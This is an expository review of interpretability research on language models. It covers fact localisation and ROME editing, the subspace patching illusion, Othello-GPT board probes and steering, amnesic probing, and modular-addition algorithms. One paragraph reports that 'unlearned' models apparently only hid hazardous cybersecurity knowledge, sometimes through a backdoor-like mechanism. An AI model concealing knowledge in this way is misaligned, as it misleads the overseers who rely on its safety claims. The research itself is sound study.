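Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so they also tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and changing the output to what the model had produced under noise. In the variant closest to tracing, which they called fact forcing, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. Across four editing methods and all these variants, tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond the choice of layer. The relationship was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it was statistically reliable but small. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result.

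Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find layers where restoring activations recovers a fact, and inferred that the weights there store it. The success of ROME, their method for editing facts, supported this inference. Hase and colleagues weakened that support by showing that edits succeed about equally well whether or not tracing points to the edited layer. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore poor evidence that layer 6 stored the original fact, although it may have. The tracing results are still valid measurements of which activations carry the answer.

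The new result fits part of the original hypothesis. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, in which case edits should work at many layers. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to a shared residual stream, a strong addition at one layer can override what others contribute. Hase and colleagues found it puzzling that so many layers could work, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Their experiments covered short English prompts and two models, the larger of which was GPT-J.

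### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an intervention can change a model's answer by changing activations in a part of the model that normally doesn't help produce it. They examined subspace patching, which replaces only the component of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Researchers use it to test whether that direction represents a feature.

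A layer with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose a positive final score means "Seattle" and a negative one means "Paris". A route outside this layer adds +1 to the score when the prompt is about the Space Needle and −1 when it is about the Eiffel Tower. Neuron A's activation is also 1 for the Space Needle and −1 for the Eiffel Tower, but no later component uses it. Neuron B's activation is 0 for both, and later components add twice that activation to the score. The layer therefore contributes nothing to either answer.

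Suppose an experimenter patches activations along the direction (1, 1) from the Eiffel Tower prompt, (−1, 0), into the run on the Space Needle prompt, (1, 0). The component along this direction is (−½, −½) for the Eiffel Tower prompt and (½, ½) for the Space Needle prompt. Replacing the Space Needle component with the Eiffel Tower one adds (−1, −1) to the Space Needle activations, which become (0, −1).

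| What the experimenter patches | Activations of A and B | Layer's contribution | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 | +1 |
| Neuron A | (−1, 0) | 0 | +1 |
| Neuron B | (1, 0) | 0 | +1 |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | 0 | +1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1) | (0, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The last patch changes the output from "Seattle" to "Paris", just as patching a real feature for the city would, but it does so by combining two neurons that could not produce the change separately. It takes the difference between the prompts from neuron A, which cannot affect the output, and uses it to change neuron B, which can. Neuron B normally has the same value for both prompts, and the patch pushes it to a value it never takes in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call the route through B a dormant parallel pathway.

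Patching both neurons transfers everything the layer computed about the Eiffel Tower, yet the table shows that doing so has no effect. An experimenter who patched only the direction (1, 1) would miss this warning sign. Makelov and colleagues recommend gathering more evidence of this sort, particularly by patching only the part of a direction that later components can read. In the example, that part is neuron B, and patching it alone has no effect.

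"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For ..." reports the illusion in the indirect object task and in factual recall. The paper doesn't reject subspace patching in general. It also presents a direction that passes its checks in the indirect object task, where researchers already knew the circuit and could use it to decide where to look.

The same arithmetic helps explain how ROME can succeed at a layer that did not supply the fact. The patch adds −2 to the layer's output on the Space Needle prompt. An editing method can make this change permanent by altering a weight. The layer's output weights are (0, 2), and the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0). If C is the identity matrix and the desired value is −2, ROME's formula gives new weights of (−2, 2). The layer now adds −2 whenever neuron A is 1, and the model answers "Paris".

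In a layer this small, the edit also reverses the answer for the Eiffel Tower, whose key is the exact opposite. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so the keys of different subjects can overlap much less. To succeed on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, the edit then needs a key that identifies the Space Needle in most contexts and an output that can reach the final answer. A layer can meet both conditions even if it did not supply "Seattle" before the edit. In the example, the original route still supplies +1 after the edit, but the new weight outweighs it.

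In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They had helped develop distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to patch, and Makelov and colleagues had counted it among the methods at risk of producing illusions. Wu and colleagues show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions reported in practice to how the experimenters trained and evaluated their directions.

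The unsettled questions are therefore whether a dormant component is enough to discredit a direction, and how often misleading directions appear when researchers train and test them well. The two groups could still disagree about a direction that works on new prompts but fails the check on its readable part. The argument about ROME does not depend on how these questions are settled. ROME searches for an output value that produces the desired answer and then writes it into the weights, so researchers cannot tell from its success whether the layer produced the old answer.

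### How many neurons a fact involves

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates individual neurons and what those neurons add to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

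This finding is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the knowledge-neuron claim, in which about four neurons hold a fact. It fits better with Dai and colleagues' own results, in which the right answer kept most of its probability after they zeroed their chosen neurons. The finding is consistent with individual neurons making an understandable contribution to factual recall, but not with each fact having a few neurons of its own.

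One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B adds "John" both when the model recalls the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is easy to describe, but the neuron is not a record of either fact. The model has to combine that output with other signals, and removing the neuron to erase one fact could weaken the other.

However, "related" is a loose standard. A prompt about the Space Needle will activate neurons for towers, Seattle and the American north-west, and some of these may support the answer much more specifically than others. Although the neurons have readable meanings, a researcher may not be able to predict from those meanings alone which fact the model will produce.

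### What the evidence supports

The location claim is best supported as a statement about averages. In the GPT models, activations at the last token of the subject's name carry enough information by the middle layers to restore much of the answer, and earlier activations depend on the fully connected layers there to affect the answer. The layers with the largest effect vary widely between individual facts, so finding where a model carries a particular fact requires tracing that fact.

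The evidence favours the view that each fact is stored across many neurons. Neither tracing nor ROME has shown that a single layer stores a fact on its own, and a model that changes its answer may still hold the old information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found this problem in "unlearning" when they examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. To support a claim that particular weights store a fact, an experimenter would need to show that removing them makes the fact unrecoverable by other routes and leaves unrelated facts intact.

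There is strong experimental evidence that facts in a language model can be edited, within limits. ROME can change a model's answer about one subject. The edit usually carries over to paraphrases and works at many different layers, but it does not carry over to the reversed statement. Causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer will work best, so anyone editing a model has to try different layers and compare the results.

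## The board representation in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its only input is a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", with no rules and no picture of the board. The moves determine the board, so researchers can check a probe's output for each square against the true state. They have no comparable ground truth for most of what a language model might represent.

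In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it is not enough to determine its current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network, which has eight layers of eight attention heads each, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained a copy without any games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The copy's error rate on games it could not have seen was 0.02%. They claimed that the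 network uses a representation of the board to predict moves, and that this representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Probes and an intervention

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each answer, and nonlinear probes with one hidden layer. As a control, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights. They also tested a network trained on about 140,000 championship games. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

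| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on 47% of squares. Probes on the random network do better because its activations preserve some information about the moves. Training the network improved the linear probes only a little, but it cut the nonlinear probes' errors from about 25% of squares to less than 2%.

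*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the nonlinear probe in this experiment might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network's activations. The control partly addresses this concern, since the same kind of probe could not recover the board from the random network's activations. But training might only have arranged the moves in a way that made the board easier for the probe to compute, so Li and colleagues also intervened on the network's activations.

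To change a white disc to black, for example, the researchers adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified that square as black. They repeated the adjustment in each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back information from the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

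Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal choice and once as a missing legal one, so 0.12 means one wrong move in about 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that legal play cannot produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for those boards, so this is the original paper's best evidence that the representation affects the network's predictions.

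### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes could recover the board state.

A short game with the moves E3, D3, C5, F3 and D2, black moving first, shows why the old labels hid this. Black's opening disc on E3 stays black until white captures it by playing F3. Suppose one number in the network's activations is +1 when the disc on E3 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

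| Last move | Player about to move | Disc on E3 | Number in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | White | Black | −1 (theirs) |
| D3 | Black | Black | +1 (mine) |
| C5 | White | Black | −1 (theirs) |
| F3 | Black | White | −1 (theirs) |
| D2 | White | White | +1 (mine) |

A linear probe can detect "mine" just by checking whether the number is positive, but it can't detect "black", because discs of either colour produce both values.

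A linear probe would still fail if it were given a second number, t, which is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If s is the first number, the disc is black when s × t is +1, but a linear probe can only compute a sum of the form as + bt + c. Its scores for the two black cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two white cases, −a + b + c and a − b + c. Because the sums are equal, no cut-off can put both black scores above both white ones. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

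With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues' linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. With the old ones, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%. Some attention heads also fit the new description. They attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, so the colour they attend to alternates each turn.

Nanda and colleagues then steered the network by adding a probe's direction to the residual stream. To change an opposing disc to the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square, which gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without steering and 0.12 with the earlier gradient method. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without steering. As in the first experiment, they had to intervene in several layers.

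The new probes also make it much less likely that the probe, rather than the model, was computing the board. They compute only a weighted sum, which cannot carry out the many dependent steps needed to work out which discs have changed colour. Colour seemed the natural label to human observers, and Nanda and colleagues cite its use as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

### What a probe score is worth

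A random network is one baseline for a probe. Another is to ask how well a classifier can do from simple facts about the input, without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor and reports how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score the probe closes:

share of the gap closed = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Othello, Garg's classifier received the move number, the square's position, and whether a disc had been placed there and, if so, when and by whom. It did not compute which discs changed colour, so any accuracy above its score must come from information about those changes. It classified 80% of squares correctly with the old labels and 81% with the new ones.

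The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor, so its accuracy gave no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap. Garg's nonlinear probe for the old labels scored only 89% and closed 45%, but Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used, so these figures underestimate how well such a probe can do.

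The baseline accuracy depends on which facts the classifier receives. It was 62% with only the move number and the square's position, and a classifier that guessed at captures would score above 80%. Garg therefore recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several baselines when none is obviously right.

The same check changes the interpretation of some probes on language models. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations had scored 94–98%. A classifier that used only the words of the conversations scored 92–98%, because the conversations came from models playing users with those attributes and contained many clues. By contrast, probes for whether a statement is true scored 97% when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, while a baseline that used only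 the words scored 49%, no better than guessing.

### One rule or many

The network might compute the board by applying one general procedure to every square, or by combining many narrow rules that each cover a few squares and are right most of the time. Either method could produce the same board and pass the same steering test.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, favour the second account. They found a neuron in an early layer that roughly implements this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belonged to that player, and the network then takes more layers to reach the right answer. Its estimate of a square often rises and falls from layer to layer, as it would if many fallible rules were correcting one another.

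The rules look more exact for the second half of the task, predicting legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two opposing discs and one of the player's own. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 (counting from zero) detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Each pattern is an instance of Othello's one rule about trapping discs, so detecting them with separate neurons amounts to applying a general rule case by case, whereas the A4 neuron is only an approximation.

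In a comment on Lin and colleagues' post, one reader objected that any program for checking legal moves becomes many small local checks when it runs in parallel. Those checks might still amount to a single algorithm if a short description could generate them all. Another reader pointed out that the obvious procedure for working out the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the network has eight layers and cannot feed the finished board from one move into its early layers at the next. Lin and colleagues call the many-rules account their best guess and say they cannot rule out an additional, simpler algorithm.

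In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing the well-fitted neurons' activations with their trees' predictions preserved most of the network's accuracy, but when the activations were replaced with their averages, accuracy fell sharply.

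They also zero-ablated the neurons whose trees responded to one particular pattern that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the square's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The tenfold difference partly reflects the strict threshold, since the average fall in probability was only twice as large, at 6.2 percentage points against 3.1. The neurons respond specifically to their own patterns, but the network can usually predict the move in other ways.

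More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a tree that well. Some may follow rules too long for four questions to capture. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without using such rules. The evidence that the model uses many local rules is therefore good for how it predicts legal moves but weaker for how it reconstructs the board.

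Earlier probes used a separate direction for each combination of square and state, 192 in all. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) treat the square and the state as distinct concepts and find structure common to these directions. This shared structure is compatible with many local rules, which could all write their results in the same format.

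### Longer games and other networks

Fallible rules should fail more often in unusual or crowded positions. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low but rises through the game, to 7.1% by move 58. Their linear probes also distinguished legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing out of turn. These results are correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing the activations would make the network break a particular rule.

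The training games also matter. Vafa's team, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that the network trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently. The championship network also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Claims of an accurate board representation should therefore be limited to networks trained on a broad sample of legal play.

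Within that limit, the finding has held in other networks. In *othello gpt 0*, a small replication on a 6 × 6 board, Wong (2025) trained a network that predicted legal moves 99.97% of the time, and linear probes again recovered the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

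Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and found a close match. They consider this stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. But they took the activations from the final layer, where accurate models should resemble one another because they are about to predict the same legal moves. The match shows that the models learned something similar, but the probes and steering tests are better evidence that they learned to represent the board.

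### Whether a readable representation is used

One way to test whether a network uses the information a probe reads is to delete the probe's direction and see whether performance drops. This means replacing each activation vector h with h − (h·w)w, where w is the direction scaled to length one. Researchers have often taken a large drop as evidence that the network needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it does not.

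In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a layer stores a disc's owner twice, as (+1, +1) for "mine" and (−1, −1) for "theirs", and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, +1) and (0, −1), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the owner perfectly from the second number.

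The effect of deleting the first number depends on which of the two the later layers read. If they read the first, performance collapses even though the second still carries the information. If they read the second, performance stays the same, even if the network depends on the information completely. The experimenter has to delete both numbers to find out whether the network depends on the information.

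In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter trains a linear probe, deletes its direction from the network's activations, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats guessing. The experimenter then runs the network with all those directions deleted and measures its performance. Jiang added a comparison with the same number of random directions, since deleting a large part of any layer harms performance.

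Jiang tested a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent designs, each with four layers and 128 numbers per position. The networks had to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even (parity), the result of successive permutations of three objects, or how deeply brackets were nested. Four training runs for each combination of network and task gave 60 cases. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of them.

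On parity and permutations, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the directions found by repeated probing reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The networks had appeared not to depend on the information only because the first deletion did not remove it. The opposite error was possible on the bracket task, where deleting one direction lowered the accuracy by nearly a third although a new probe could still decode the depth.

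Jiang set a limit of 100 directions, and many cases reached it before the probes fell to chance. In one recurrent design, new probes for parity still scored 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Jiang's own argument implies that the drop in the network's accuracy in such a case cannot settle whether the information is necessary. The evidence is cleaner for the second version of Mamba, where parity probes fell to 52% and the network lost 97% of its accuracy above chance.

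Complete erasure did not always have this effect. In one run of the first version of Mamba, 23 deletions reduced the parity probes' accuracy to 51%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, which this method does not remove. Deletion can also remove information needed for other purposes, because the deleted directions may overlap with others that the network uses.

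In two larger pretrained models, repeated deletion removed most of the above-chance accuracy on parity: 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with 1–2% when random directions were deleted. But probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases across the parity and bracket tasks, even though up to 256 directions could be deleted.

The main evidence on Othello-GPT comes from editing activations rather than deleting information from them. Li et al. and Nanda et al. edited the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. The subspace patching illusion shows that an intervention along a direction can succeed through a normally inactive pathway. That explanation is less likely here, because the edits correctly changed whole sets of predicted legal moves, including on boards that cannot occur in play.

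Steering shows that the representation can control the moves, but not that the network always needs it. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found that the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, even when they required only the squares that make those moves legal to be correct. When most squares are full, the network may be able to use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. Steering still worked after move 30, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without it, so the board affects the final predictions even then. To test whether the network needs the representation, an experimenter would have to erase a square's state by repeated probing and check that nonlinear probes could not recover it either.

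Later experiments confirmed the central claim from 2022 that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that changing this representation changes its moves as the rules require. They corrected the claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear. Li and colleagues correctly found that linear probes cannot read a disc's colour, but this was because they labelled discs as black or white. Linear probes can read the same board almost perfectly when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

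## The algorithm networks learn for modular addition

Modular addition, like Othello, has exact rules, so researchers can compare a network's internal numbers with the mathematics of the task. Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. For example, 8 + 6 is 14, which is 2 modulo 12. Small networks trained on part of the addition table often show grokking. They quickly memorise their training examples but fail on the rest of the table, then quite abruptly begin to get the rest right after many more passes through the same examples.

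*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network generalised to the other pairs after about 10,000 passes through the training data, and the paper claimed to have worked out its whole algorithm. Others then found networks that seemed to add in a different way, and researchers still disagree about how different the two methods are.

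### The clock

In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, each unit is 30°, a twelfth of a turn:

1. The network represents 8 by the cosine and sine of 240°, which are (−0.50, −0.87), and 6 by those of 180°, which are (−1, 0).
2. It combines them using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (0.50, 0.87), the point at 60°. This is the same direction as 240° + 180° = 420°.
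3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle per unit. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

The right answer's lead over its neighbours is small, so the network repeats the procedure at several frequencies. At frequency 5, for example, each unit is 150°, and the answers 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 5 gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The next-highest score is now 1, for the answers 0 and 4.

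The transformer for modulus 113 used five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues wrote its logits as a sum of waves in a and b and set some of the waves to zero. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. One step earlier, ten directions in the neurons' activations (a cosine and a sine for each key frequency) carry the result to the logits. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73).

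The same method showed that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The network began to rely on the key frequencies after about 1,400 passes through the training data. Its performance on unseen pairs jumped much later, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

### The pizza

The second step of the clock multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies input-dependent numbers together. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with constant attention weights, so it could only add the two vectors before passing them to the fully connected layer. It still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly.

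They concluded that this network averages the two vectors. In the example, the average of (−0.50, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43), a point inside the circle at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, which again means 2. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre. For example, the average for 7 + 7 is at 210° and the one for 1 + 1 is directly opposite, at 30°. The network therefore has to find which pair of opposite slices the average falls in, which is why the algorithm is called "pizza". Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, this needs only absolute values, which a fully connected layer can compute easily.

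The average is closer to the centre when the two inputs are further apart on the circle, which weakens the signal. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The four sums below all equal 2 modulo 12, but only the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs.

| Sum | Difference | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
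| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The averages for 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 are both exactly at the centre, so a pizza network using this circle cannot tell the two sums apart, even though their answers are 2 and 4. With an odd modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Using several circles largely solves the problem. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the clock formula explained 75%.

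### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors, using the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. Averaging treats both vectors alike, so the gradients should match, whereas in the clock the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for a standard transformer.

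Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. In a pizza network, pairs with the same difference get similar logits, so distance irrelevance is low. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention.

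Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these two extremes by mixing constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with little learned attention mostly used the pizza algorithm and those with a lot mostly used the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention to use the clock. They suggest that this is because extra width helps the fully connected layer more than it helps attention. Some networks may use the clock at one frequency and the pizza at another. The classification leaves out most of the networks they trained, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

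The pizza algorithm also makes one of the 2023 ablations weaker evidence for the clock. Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that depend on a + b at the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%. A pizza network should pass this test too, because discarding everything that depends on a − b replaces the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| with its average, about 0.64, for every pair, which would help with the difficult pairs. The clock's formula, which has no a − b factor, explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits, and this is better evidence for the clock.

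### One algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem splits a modular sum into smaller ones when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, as 12 is of 3 and 4. Take 8 + 6 modulo 12. Dividing 8 and 6 by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2, which makes it 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 0 and 2, so the answer must also leave 2 when divided by 4, which makes it 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

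A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. In the example, the numbers nearest to 2 at frequency 1 are 1 and 3, followed by 0 and 4. At frequency 5 they are 7 and 9, followed by 0 and 4. Only 2 is at the centre of both sets. The numbers 0 and 4 are fairly close to it in both, and they are the wrong answers that scored 1 out of 2 earlier.

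A handful of frequencies is enough. If a network adds up m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and seven for a modulus ten times larger.

McCracken and colleagues tested the proposal on networks with one to four layers. They fitted sine waves to the neurons' inputs and replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% under a wide range of training settings. For the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, consistent with the formula. With a modulus of 66, networks of every type tended to learn frequencies that divide 66, which are the ones used in the ordinary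 theorem.

The sine-wave fits support the remainder theorem less than they may appear to. A neuron whose input follows a sine wave is active on a run of neighbouring points, so it satisfies the definition of an approximate coset almost automatically. The formula for m also assumes scores of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), so it can succeed whether or not the process is described in terms of cosets. The preference for divisors of 66 is more specific evidence, but networks often learned only one such frequency, together with others that do not divide the modulus.

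The common description leaves out how the weights combine a and b, which is the whole difference between the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues omit this deliberately, comparing their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They do not know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency instead of a few.

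### Do clocks exist?

Some of the same researchers later argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the two algorithms are also alike in their details. They downloaded a clock and a pizza from Zhong and colleagues' published models and examined the inputs to the neurons at one frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a filled disc, as averaging predicts, rather than the circle that the clock algorithm would produce. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close. After training 703 networks of each type, the researchers concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

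Their own measurements suggest a less sweeping conclusion. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separates the two types of network, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity still differ strongly between them. A few neurons in the standard transformers also receive a wave in a + b, which averaging alone cannot produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Standard transformers would then do a little of the multiplication in attention and most of it in the fully connected layer. This explanation corrects the claim that attention does the multiplying, but the formula for the scores remains a good approximation in those networks.

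In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) test the pizza algorithm more directly in two-layer networks that add the input vectors. They trained a network with the usual nonlinear function, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, then replaced it after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4% with the cube or with no nonlinearity. The network therefore depends on treating opposite points alike, as the pizza algorithm requires.

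They also calculated the combined output of many such neurons. With squares in place of ReLU, each neuron's signal includes the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), which equals ½ + ½cos(w(a − b)). Multiplying this by cos(w(a + b − c)) gives a wave that peaks at c = a + b and two waves, each half as large, that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the network would give 2 the highest score but also raise the scores of 4 (8 + 8) and 0 (6 + 6). Larger weights widen the gap between the scores until the right answer has almost all the probability.

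### Square waves and logarithms

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that in networks with one hidden ReLU layer the input weights are close to square waves, which switch between a high and a low value instead of varying smoothly. The phases, or positions, of these waves still followed the rule that earlier studies had found for sine waves, in which the output wave's phase is the sum of the two input phases.

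Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the labels replaced by wrong ones, and these networks got only 0.40% of unseen sums right. But when Swaroop read off each neuron's frequency and phases and rebuilt the weights as ideal waves, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The original weights had encoded most of the algorithm, even though the networks could not carry it out. Finding the right waves in a network's weights is therefore not enough to show that those waves produce its answers.

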